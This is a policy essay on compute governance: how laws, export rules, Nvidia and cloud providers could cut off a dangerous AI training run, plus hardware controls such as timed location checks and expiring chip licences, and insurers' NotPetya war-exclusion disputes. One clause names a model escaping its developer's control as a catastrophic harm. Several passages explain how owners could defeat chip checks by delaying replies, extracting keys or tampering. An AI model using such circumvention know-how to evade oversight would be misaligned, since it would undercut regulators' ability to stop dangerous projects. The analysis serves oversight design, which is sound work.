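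The provision applied to American and foreign customers alike, so it would have covered the leading laboratories. But it left out some clusters that could train a covered model, because it counted only those with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 2 × 10^15 eight-bit operations a second, so a cluster would have needed about 50,000 of them. A run slightly longer than the earlier 145-day example would pass 10^26 operations on 20,000 chips. It would also cost more than $100 million at any price above about $1.45 per chip-hour. The bill would therefore have applied to the developer but not to the company renting out the chips.

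The shutdown requirement obliged operators to be able to switch off a customer's machines but did not specify when they should do so. An operator could have complied by having a tested shutdown procedure, even if it never used it. The bill required more of developers, who had to describe in detail "the conditions under which a developer would enact a full shutdown" and make senior staff responsible for following their safety plans. Cluster operators had no similar duty to set conditions in advance. If a testing laboratory had sent an operator evidence that a customer's model was dangerous, the operator could have stopped the training run but would have had no obligation to read the evidence.

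The ability to cut off a customer would still have been useful to someone with the authority to order it. If a court had ordered a developer to stop and the developer had refused, the cluster operator could have carried out the order quickly. Operators also couldn't have told officials that they had no way to isolate a customer. SB 1047 therefore addressed the practical side of a cutoff but did almost nothing to settle the harder question of who should order one.

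Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that rules aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. His objection also applies to the cluster provision, since it relied on the same threshold.

### The 2024 proposal on foreign customers

The federal government had started from a different worry, that foreign hackers were renting American servers. In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed that US companies renting out computing infrastructure verify their foreign customers' identities. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024), providers would have needed a written programme for identifying foreign customers and would have had to report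 any transaction with a foreign person that could lead to the training of a large AI model useful for malicious hacking.

These reports would have gone to the Commerce Department, of which the bureau is part, whereas SB 1047 did not name a recipient for warnings about a customer. Providers would have collected the information, but the government would have made the most important decisions about access. Under the 2021 executive order behind the proposal, the department could prohibit or set conditions on accounts held by particular foreigners, or by customers in countries where hackers commonly rented such services.

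As a safety measure, the proposal had two large gaps. It required reports only on training by foreign customers, so Anthropic or OpenAI could have trained any model on Amazon's machines without triggering one. The reports were also limited to models that could help with hacking. If a provider learned that a foreign customer's model could help design a biological weapon, it would have had to report the model only if it also looked useful for hacking, though a very capable model probably would.

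Arnold & Porter's *Dept of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product* (2024) explains that the proposal's identity checks came from Trump's executive order of January 2021 and its reports on AI training from Biden's of October 2023. When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, he removed the instruction to require training reports but left the basis for the identity checks in place. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule on either. It could in principle still finalize the identity-check rule, which would reveal who the foreign customers were but not what they were training.

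### Compute rented to Chinese companies

US officials have since focused on companies in China that rent chips they are barred from buying. The Commerce Department had long treated such rentals as a service outside its export rules. As a result, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese demand for the chips moved to data centres in neighbouring countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips.

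In May 2025 the department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, Biden's plan for licensing chip exports worldwide. At the same time it published guidance on training AI models for companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Suppliers of chips or computing services for such training might need a licence if they knew that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The department also advised exporters to look closely at data centres of more than 10 megawatts.

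The guidance made outside evidence legally relevant, because "knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability. It didn't require providers to test models or investigate every customer. But if a researcher had given a provider convincing evidence that a Chinese customer was training a model for a weapons programme, the provider might have needed a licence to continue, and could have broken the law by ignoring the warning. The same evidence about an American developer would not have created a licence requirement or made it illegal to ignore the warning.

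Congress has tried to give the department clearer authority over rented compute. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) reports. The bill would let the department require licences for remote access to controlled technology and penalise companies that provided access without one. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), it would apply where use of the technology "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The bill would also let the department write rules on what cloud providers must check, though it contains no such rules itself.

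Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version in December 2025. In February 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged senators to pass it quickly (*Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate*, 2026). The think tank IAPS also supports the bill, but its *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* warned that the Senate text defined cloud services too narrowly. By mid-November the bill had not become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless the Senate acts first. Lawmakers may achieve the same thing through the annual defence bill, to which Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report they are trying to add chip restrictions (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). One draft in circulation would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

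Without waiting for Congress, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the sender knows that the data centre gives, or will give, companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country access to a significant amount of compute. It also binds the data centre's operator, who needs a separate licence to start serving such customers after the chips arrive, because the department treats the change as a transfer. Operators that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

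The threshold is low. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100 chips would exceed it, whereas a cluster under SB 1047 would need about 50,000. The department also adds up the compute a customer can reach across linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a customer across them. A customer that divided its work between unrelated operators might still stay below the threshold at each.

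The rule requires a chip seller to obtain evidence of a data centre's checks on its customers, including whether companies from the listed countries own or control any of those customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide this evidence, the seller must presume that the chips are going to a prohibited use unless it can resolve the doubt. This goes further than most know-your-customer rules, because a data centre that doesn't provide the evidence may lose its supply of chips.

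An operator that can't get a licence has to stop serving the customer above the threshold. This is the closest the current rules come to a compulsory cutoff, but it depends on the customer's nationality and the amount of compute. The department exempts systems that only recommend products or content, but a Chinese company training a harmless translation model could still need its provider to get a licence, while an American company training something much more dangerous could use the same machines without one. The rule also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States.

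It is also unclear whether the department had the authority to issue the whole rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had pushed for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The department now says that its 2023 rules already covered data centres whose main remote user was a Chinese company, and suggests that violators report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such assertions "contestable". A data centre operator could challenge the rule in court, but it would be challenging the agency that decides whether it can get more chips.

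| Text | Who it binds | What triggers the duty | What the company must find out | When it must cut off access | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, cluster provision (vetoed) | Operators of very large clusters | A customer uses enough compute to train a covered model | Who the customer is and whether it means to train such a model | Never stated; it must only be able to | Not stated |
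| Commerce proposal, 2024 (no final rule) | US providers of computing infrastructure | A foreign customer opens an account or trains a large model | The customer's identity and relevant training runs | If Commerce bans the account | Commerce |
| Commerce guidance, May 2025 | Suppliers of chips or compute | Knowledge of training for certain weapons or military intelligence uses | Warning signs about the customer | If it needs a licence and has none | Supplier first, then Commerce |
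| Remote Access Security Act (not passed) | Nobody until Commerce writes rules | Remote use that could seriously threaten security or foreign policy | Whatever the rules require | If the rules require a licence and it has none | Commerce |
| Commerce rule, November 2026 (in force) | Chip sellers and foreign data centres | Significant compute for companies from listed countries | Who the customers are and who owns them | If it needs a licence and has none | Commerce |

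### Laws that bind only developers

California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which became law without a duty on cluster operators. According to an analysis for the California Legislature (2025), it requires large frontier developers, those with revenues above $500 million, to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks. It also creates a state channel for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents. An employee of a cloud provider could presumably use this channel to warn the state. But nothing requires the provider to report, and a test result that shows only what a model might do may not count as an incident.

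New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also puts its safety duties on large developers. So does the part of the EU AI Act that covers the most capable general-purpose models, though it calls these developers "providers". A cloud company has those duties if it puts its own model on the European market, but not just because it rents machines to someone else who does. The EU Act also expects companies that supply components or services for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, to give the makers of those systems the information and help they need to comply. A cloud company might fall under that rule, but it would only have to help its customer and would have no duty to judge or stop it.

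In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House. Google and Nvidia are important suppliers to other AI companies. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These commitments concern how each company runs itself, and they can't be enforced in court. Signing the accord therefore didn't commit Google to act on a warning about Anthropic's models, even though Anthropic trains on Google's chips.

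Anthropic's draft law follows the same approach. *Politico* first reported the draft in October 2026, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) sets out its main terms. Developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and accept regular reviews by outside evaluators. The earlier Anthropic framework behind the draft would cover only companies that train very large models and have either more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or an AI research budget above $1 billion a year. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

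That would give one kind of third-party finding a definite recipient and deadline. But the department could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model only if the model was foreseeably likely to soon cause over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, no other federal agency could suspend a model.

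Baker Botts mentions no duty on cloud providers in its description of the draft. The draft might still affect them indirectly, because a federal injunction can bind people who know of it and actively help the defendant disobey. If a judge ordered a developer to stop running a model and the developer carried on, a provider that knowingly kept the model online could be in contempt of court. A provider that took the model offline would be following the judge's decision and would not need to assess the danger itself.

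People who wanted stronger rules criticised the draft. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports complaints that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic promised changes. Its head of federal affairs said the company wanted states to keep a role in regulating "a lab's capacity to shut down a model", in a reply quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Even this concerns the laboratory's own capacity, not its cloud provider's. On 30 November Amodei published a broader outline for legislation, with mandatory testing and limits on using new models to build their successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The outline gives principles for regulating developers and is not a bill.

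Two other federal proposals go further by giving officials emergency powers over AI companies. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order to a frontier developer whose activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The planned AI Kill Switch Act would require certain companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their AI systems, similar to the capability in SB 1047. It would also let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents, though by then it could be too late. If the covered companies included cloud providers, the act would supply most of what California's cluster provision lacked.

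### Whether to bind suppliers as well

The best argument for including suppliers is that a developer may refuse to stop a dangerous project. It has the most to lose from a shutdown and the best opportunity to hide a problem. A law that covers developers alone works only if they comply or officials can force them to in time. A cloud provider can turn off the machines even if the developer objects. This matters most when the developer is based abroad, because the US government may have no power over it but plenty over the American company whose machines it uses.

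Supplier duties could also cover developers that other laws miss. A well-funded new laboratory with no sales falls below SB 53's revenue threshold, so it escapes the duties reserved for large developers. It would still have to rent chips, and the provider's records would reveal the project before it had released anything or earned any revenue.

If Amazon alone had stopped selling Fable 5 in June, customers could have gone to Google or Microsoft. Equal duties would also give a provider less reason to ignore a warning, because its rivals would have to respond to it in the same way.

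The main objection is that providers know much less about a model than its developer does. If the law punished them for missing a danger, many would protect themselves by refusing unusual customers, and small laboratories would probably suffer first. The November rule already applies similar pressure by presuming the worst of a data centre that won't answer questions. That may be reasonable for ownership, since documents can usually show who owns a customer, but it is much harder to document whether a half-trained model will be dangerous.

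Dividing the duty could also make developers feel less responsible, since they might treat a provider's approval as evidence of safety. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider whether shutting down a model could disrupt critical infrastructure. A cloud provider might be unable to judge this, because it may not know which hospitals or power companies rely on its customer's model.

There is also a political objection. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, suggested that people who don't trust the executive branch to use emergency shutdown powers responsibly might reasonably want to weaken them. Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him on how easily a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse them. Abuse would be harder to stop if the order went to a supplier, because Anthropic would have every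 reason to fight an unjustified shutdown in court, but Amazon might comply to stay on good terms with the government. The developer would therefore need its own right to challenge orders addressed to its suppliers.

Most of these objections apply to making a provider judge the danger, and they have less force against making it keep records, pass on warnings and carry out lawful orders. A provider with those duties wouldn't need to know whether a model was dangerous, and the law could protect it from lawsuits over mistaken orders. SB 1047 would have required the records and the ability to act. The FRONTIER Act would let an official give the order, but the order would go to the developer. A short amendment could extend it to the companies whose machines the developer rents, though this wouldn't affect a developer that owns its data centres.

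## Nvidia and the demand for controls built into chips

A developer that owns its data centres has no cloud provider to cut it off, but it still needs chips, and Nvidia is the largest designer of them. Nvidia can refuse to supply more, but it says it can't switch off the ones it has already sold. Some researchers want controls built into the hardware so that a chip could prove where it is, stop working when a licence ran out, or block an unauthorised training run. Congress is close to requiring something much narrower, a way to check whether chips sent abroad have ended up in China.

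### What Nvidia can withhold

While chips are scarce, Nvidia can set conditions on who gets them. In November 2026 its sales staff reportedly told cloud companies that Chinese customers could make up no more than 49% of their business under new contracts. *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) says the staff gave the instruction verbally and that Nvidia hasn't confirmed it. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia must also enrol in Nvidia's monitoring programme to become official partners, which gives them preferred access to chips, according to *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware). Nvidia stopped shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand after the Commerce Department issued its November rule on remote access, according to *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*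 (Tom's Hardware).

These steps all concerned China, but Nvidia could impose safety conditions in the same way. It could fill a developer's orders last unless the developer accepted outside testing. The developer might then try a server maker or a reseller, since Nvidia sells many of its chips through other companies. That could work for a small order, but a developer that wanted tens of thousands of the newest chips would find it hard to buy them without Nvidia noticing.

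Refusing repairs would achieve much less. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a cluster of 20,000 chips would lose about 36 during a 145-day training run. Frontier training may wear chips out faster, but a developer could buy spares in advance or finish with the remaining chips.

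Nvidia has more legal power over its software. Most AI code written for its chips relies on CUDA, its programming platform, which customers use under licence. The standard CUDA licence of the early 2020s let Nvidia terminate the agreement if a customer broke the terms and didn't correct the breach within 30 days, or if Nvidia decided that continued use was no longer commercially viable. After termination, the customer had to stop using the software and delete it. Nvidia warned in the licence that it had not tested CUDA for uses in which a failure could endanger life, but the licence did not forbid building a dangerous AI model. A large developer may have negotiated different terms.

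Nvidia has used software licences before to restrict chips that people had already bought. In 2017 it barred most data-centre use of the software that runs its gaming chips. But CUDA doesn't require Nvidia's permission each time it runs, so a developer whose licence was terminated could keep using it until a court intervened. Withholding updates would make the developer's software slower and less secure, but probably too gradually to stop a training run that lasts only months.

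Nvidia told Reuters in December 2025 that its chips contain no feature that lets the company "or a remote actor" disable them, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*. So Nvidia can currently constrain a project mostly by limiting its future growth.

### Finding a chip by timing its replies

The most developed location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The server checks the signature, to confirm that the right chip answered, and measures how long the reply took.

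Suppose the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. The signal had to go out and come back, so it spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way:

0.005 seconds × 300,000 km per second = 1,500 km at the speed of light

0.005 seconds × 200,000 km per second = 1,000 km through optical fibre, where light is about a third slower

The chip must therefore be within 1,500 km of the server, or within about 1,000 km if the signal went through fibre all the way. It is probably much closer, because network equipment and the chip itself add delay and cables rarely run straight.

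If the server is in Singapore, a 10-millisecond reply rules out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. A 20-millisecond reply is inconclusive. It allows for a distance of up to 3,000 km, but a busy network may have delayed the reply from a chip much closer than that. Servers need to be much closer to the chip when a border is near. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so even a 2-millisecond reply to a server there wouldn't rule out China. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes how several servers can narrow the area by each measuring its distance to the chip.

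Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware, the basic software built into a chip, would cost less than $1 million to develop for this purpose, and that a network of servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. They report that researchers have already built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100.

An owner can undermine the check by slowing a chip's replies to obscure its location, and an unusually fast private connection can cause a wrong estimate if the system assumes ordinary internet speeds. Neither method can make a chip appear closer to a server than the speed of light allows. Someone who took control of a landmark server could falsify the measurements, and someone who extracted a chip's secret key could use another chip to send replies in its place. The check works only when a chip is running and connected, so it can't locate one stored in a warehouse or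 being shipped.

Avellar and Grunewald would therefore use timing to find suspicious cases and then send inspectors. Inspectors need help too, because a serial number sticker is easier to fake than a timed, signed reply. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling, alleging that they set up dummy servers with copied serial numbers to stand in for machines that had already gone to China.

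### Licences that expire and chips that check their own work

A location check only reports where a chip is, while an expiring licence would let somebody stop the chip after its sale. In 2024 James Petrie, a researcher who works on such controls, published a design called offline licensing. A regulator issues a digitally signed licence for a particular chip, good for a set amount of use. The chip checks the signature and counts down the remaining use as it works. When the licence runs out, the chip stops until its owner loads a new one. The regulator can therefore stop a chip by refusing the next licence, without sending a shutdown command or even having a connection to the chip.

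The length of the licence determines how quickly a refusal takes effect. With 90-day licences, a refusal could take up to 90 days to stop a developer, which is no faster than the notice period in SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic. A 145-day run would need at least one renewal, so the regulator would get a chance to stop it. Weekly licences would work much faster, but if the licensing system broke down for more than a week, every chip that depended on it would stop.

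Petrie thought a firmware update could add a basic version to existing chips with the right security features, which he said the H100 appeared to have. Physical tampering could defeat it, though he expected tampering to be hard to do reliably across thousands of chips. Nvidia already sells software that lets several users share a chip and reduces performance when it can't obtain a licence. The idea is therefore familiar to the industry, but a frontier developer doesn't need that software to train a model.

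Chips could also record what they do. Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral student at Harvard, proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a short fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would later give an inspector an account of the training run, and the inspector would repeat small parts of the run to check whether the fingerprints matched. The inspector could then tell whether the developer had hidden a large run or lied about how it trained the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a related approach in which chips would log traces of their activity for confidential analysis. It says this would give the fullest view of how chips are used, but that owners might have to replace chips whose security features weren't strong enough.

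A more ambitious design, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a secure processor beside the AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant casing. The processor would monitor the chip's activity and could block work that broke a rule, such as a limit on total computation or on how many chips may train a model together. Like a cloud provider, it could measure the size of a training run but not its danger, so a regulator would have to base its rule on size, or allow a run only with a certificate from someone who had tested earlier versions of the model.

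| Control | Effect on a chip already sold | Stage reached by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Timed location check | None; it limits where the chip can be | Prototype on the H100; Nvidia offers its own monitoring software |
| Expiring licence | Stops it if nobody renews the licence | Design for AI chips |
| Signed record of work | None; it lets an inspector check the owner's claims | Some security features exist; the full scheme is a design |
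| Secure processor that enforces limits | Blocks work that breaks a rule | Mainly a design |

Controls would be easier to add to new chips than to those already in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that only a few companies can make advanced chips, so a government could require a control at the factory. To add one to existing chips, the government would first have to find them. It would rely partly on owners to report what they have, and a developer planning to defy a regulator would have good reason not to report its chips.

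### How location checks reached Congress

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on 15 May 2025, and the Senate had a companion bill. According to AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), the bill would have required location verification before advanced chips left the country, as well as reports of tampering or diversion. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* adds that officials would have had to study further controls, including "workload verification", and could then have made them compulsory.

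At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reproduces the regulator's claim that American AI experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's chips had location tracking and remote shutdown. The regulator may have treated proposals for future chips as descriptions of existing ones.

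Nvidia responded within a week. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Nvidia published the post in English and Chinese, which suggests that it was addressing Beijing as well as Washington.

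In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that customers can install to monitor their data-centre chips. It can't change how the chips work, according to Nvidia's *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management*. It can show where they are, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out that Nvidia couldn't switch off smuggled chips it found this way. The software, now called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. Nvidia says it can verify cryptographically that a chip is genuine and its configuration is unaltered, but only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

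The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, shortly after the Super Micro charges. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the committee's softened version didn't force companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown, and that it let the Commerce Secretary waive some rules. A draft published by the House Rules Committee, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), had already listed regular on-site audits as an alternative to timed replies. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government about $12 million through 2031.

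The Senate then added the measure to its version of the annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Trump administration had discussed the chip provisions with lawmakers but hadn't endorsed them. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the act in the final package, according to people quoted in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. She describes the expected requirement as either location tracking or inventory monitoring. The act is not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

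Three days before Scott's approval, Nvidia said it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It said the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that the number was growing. Nvidia hasn't said what will happen to customers that don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

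### Enforcement, security and trust

Supporters of location checks want them because the government can't inspect every data centre that buys American chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that officials must now either restrict exports broadly, which sends buyers to Chinese suppliers, or allow more exports and accept more smuggling. If chips could show where they were, officials could approve more sales with less risk.

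Avellar and Grunewald also see a longer-term use. Countries may one day agree to limit AI development and need a way to check that others are complying. Export controls would give them practice with the technology before they had to rely on it.

Nvidia argues that kill switches are a security risk, because a feature that lets an authorised person disable a chip may let a hacker do the same. The company points to the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in 1993 as a way to encrypt phone calls while keeping access for itself. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, a researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in the chip a year later, and only one commercial phone ever used it. The centre doubts that location checks would work reliably on a large scale.

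The security argument is much stronger against expiring licences than against location checks. An expiring licence must be able to stop the chip, so an attacker who disrupted renewals could shut down many data centres at once, and one who stole the signing key could give dangerous projects as many licences as they wanted. A location check doesn't need that power, though a flaw in its software might expose information about a data centre or give an attacker a way in. Nvidia combines these cases when it discusses "kill switches" in its post, and it also warns about hospital scanners and air-traffic systems that use its chips. A law could exempt those systems by covering only the most powerful data-centre chips.

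Nvidia's technical objection is now much weaker. An industry group that includes Nvidia had said that tracking was untested and might not be feasible, according to Eastland. Nvidia now requires some customers to use its own version. It could reply that software the customer installs and can inspect is safer than a fixed feature of the chip. That is fair, but a customer who wants to smuggle chips can leave the software off, unless Nvidia notices that the chips are not reporting and acts on it.

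Losing buyers' trust hurts Nvidia, but the damage is hard to measure. No law required any tracking when China issued its summons, which shows that a proposal alone can damage the company's reputation. But Beijing also wants to build up its own chip industry and has banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres, so Nvidia might have lost many of its Chinese sales anyway. It still sold $2.4 billion worth of less advanced chips to the region in the three months to October 2026, but has told investors to expect nothing from China. Nvidia has more to fear from buyers in friendly countries, who may accept a location check but object to chips that Washington could let expire.

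### A dangerous project in Memphis

Suppose a testing laboratory showed that a model in training at a data centre in Memphis could help its users make a biological weapon. A location check on the chips would reveal no violation, because the developer bought or rented them legally and they are in Memphis, where they should be.

The Chip Security Act wouldn't even require the check there. The version filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June applies to chips exported to a foreign country or transferred within one, and is meant to show whether someone has illegally diverted them. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out, so a company on another continent can rent time on a chip that is where it is supposed to be.

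The act could still do a little to constrain dangerous projects. If smuggling became harder, a developer that had lost its American suppliers would have more trouble starting again in secret abroad. Officials would also learn to track large numbers of chips. With a similar register for chips inside the United States, they could see who owned a large cluster even when no cloud provider was involved.

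An expiring licence could stop the Memphis project. It would work on chips that the developer owned, where the proposals to use cloud providers are weakest. SpaceX, for example, couldn't renew a licence that only a regulator could sign. The regulator would need authority from Congress, a standard of evidence and a way for the developer to appeal, because a refusal might also take down a service that thousands of businesses use. A developer could limit that damage by keeping training and public services on separate chips, with separate licences.

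A licensing scheme for Nvidia's chips alone would also leave a developer such as Anthropic free to keep using Google and Amazon chips. The scheme would have to cover every major chip designer, including companies that design chips for their own use. Unless owners agreed to update their existing chips, replacing enough of them with new ones would take years. If a danger were discovered soon, a court order or a cloud provider's ability to cut off service would be far more useful.

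### What Nvidia stands to gain and lose

Nvidia has recently taken on some of the work that a mandate would require. It has created a team for "national security risk evaluation of products, services and customers", according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. The team's head reports to the chief executive. A laboratory with evidence against one of Nvidia's customers could reasonably send it to this team. But Nvidia set up the team while Congress was investigating how its chips reached China, and the team has no obligation to assess a warning about an American developer's model.

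Nvidia's record suggests that it resists limits on its sales until resisting becomes politically damaging. In 2025 it helped defeat the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on its chips. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that lawmakers dropped the provision from that year's defence bill despite support from both parties. Senator Jim Banks, the act's sponsor, told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in December 2026 that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against the act. By then Huang was saying that American companies should get the best chips first.

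Like SpaceX, Nvidia could probably replace a single customer easily while demand exceeds supply, but it could lose more in the long term. A developer that Nvidia had cut off would probably move as much work as it could to Google's or Amazon's chips and stay there, and other customers might do the same as a precaution.

Nvidia also invests in the companies it would have to judge. In 2025 it announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI and up to $10 billion in Anthropic. If Nvidia withheld chips from a developer it partly owned, it would reduce the value of its own stake. If the developer relied mostly on rival chips, people would suspect Nvidia of punishing it for using them. Nvidia and Anthropic argued publicly that year over export controls, which Anthropic wanted to tighten, so if Nvidia had refused to sell to Anthropic and cited safety, its reason would have been especially hard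 to believe.

In September 2026, Nvidia confirmed a $12.93 billion deal to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open AI models, and promised to keep the site open, The Next Web reported. Owning the site would let Nvidia remove a dangerous model within minutes, without using controls built into chips, though it couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in keeping models available, because many people who run open models need its chips, and each removal would make developers less willing to trust the site with their work.

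## How insurers came to exclude state-backed cyberattacks

Insurers can refuse to cover a kind of loss, though they can't switch off a data centre or hold back a chip. From March 2023, Lloyd's of London required the insurers in its market to exclude losses from the most serious state-backed cyberattacks. The change followed years of argument over NotPetya, malware that several governments blamed on Russia. Insurers had to specify how to establish that a government was responsible for an attack. The standard cloud terms at Amazon, Google and Microsoft contain no comparable rule for deciding whether an AI model is dangerous.

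### NotPetya and the claims that followed

The NotPetya malware began spreading on 27 June 2017. Attackers had broken into the Ukrainian company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program, and hidden it in the program's updates. The American drug company Merck used M.E.Doc in Ukraine. NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in all, according to the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023). It reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it hit the oil company Rosneft. The Record's *Mondelez and Zurich reach settlement in NotPetya cyberattack insurance suit* puts the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion.

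*Insurance in Times of War* (Masters, 2022) reports that Merck lost $1.4 billion. The company had 26 "all risks" property policies, which cover damage from any cause they don't exclude, with combined limits of $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. Merck's policies counted corrupted data as damage but didn't mention cyberattacks by governments, so any cover for those attacks was implicit, or "silent".

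Most of the insurers refused to pay in August 2018, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents. More than 30 insurers were involved at the start, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024). Many later settled, and the last eight were disputing $699 million of cover.

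The snack maker Mondelez had a similar dispute with Zurich American Insurance. Mondelez lost 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops to NotPetya, and claimed more than $100 million under a property policy that covered "the malicious introduction of a machine code or instruction". Masters writes that Zurich first agreed to advance $10 million. Zurich then refused the claim on 1 June 2018, citing a nearly identical war exclusion, withdrew the refusal in July and renewed it on 9 October. Mondelez sued the next day. The companies announced a settlement on 27 October 2022, before the trial had finished (Wood 2022, *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close*). They kept the terms private, and no court ruled on Zurich's use of the exclusion.

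### Why Merck won

A New Jersey trial judge ruled for Merck in December 2021, and the state's appeals court agreed on 1 May 2023. Under New Jersey law, once a loss falls within a policy's cover, the insurer must prove that an exclusion applies, and courts read exclusions narrowly. Merck's insurers argued that "hostile" in the exclusion included anything a government did out of ill will, but the appeals court held that the exclusion required military action.

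The court found support in older cases. Courts had applied war exclusions to the German sinking of the Lusitania and to a fire that a military parachute flare started at a milk plant near Saigon. Both losses arose from actual fighting. The trial judge added that insurers had known for years that governments carried out cyberattacks, yet had left their wording almost unchanged. Merck could therefore expect the exclusion to cover only traditional warfare.

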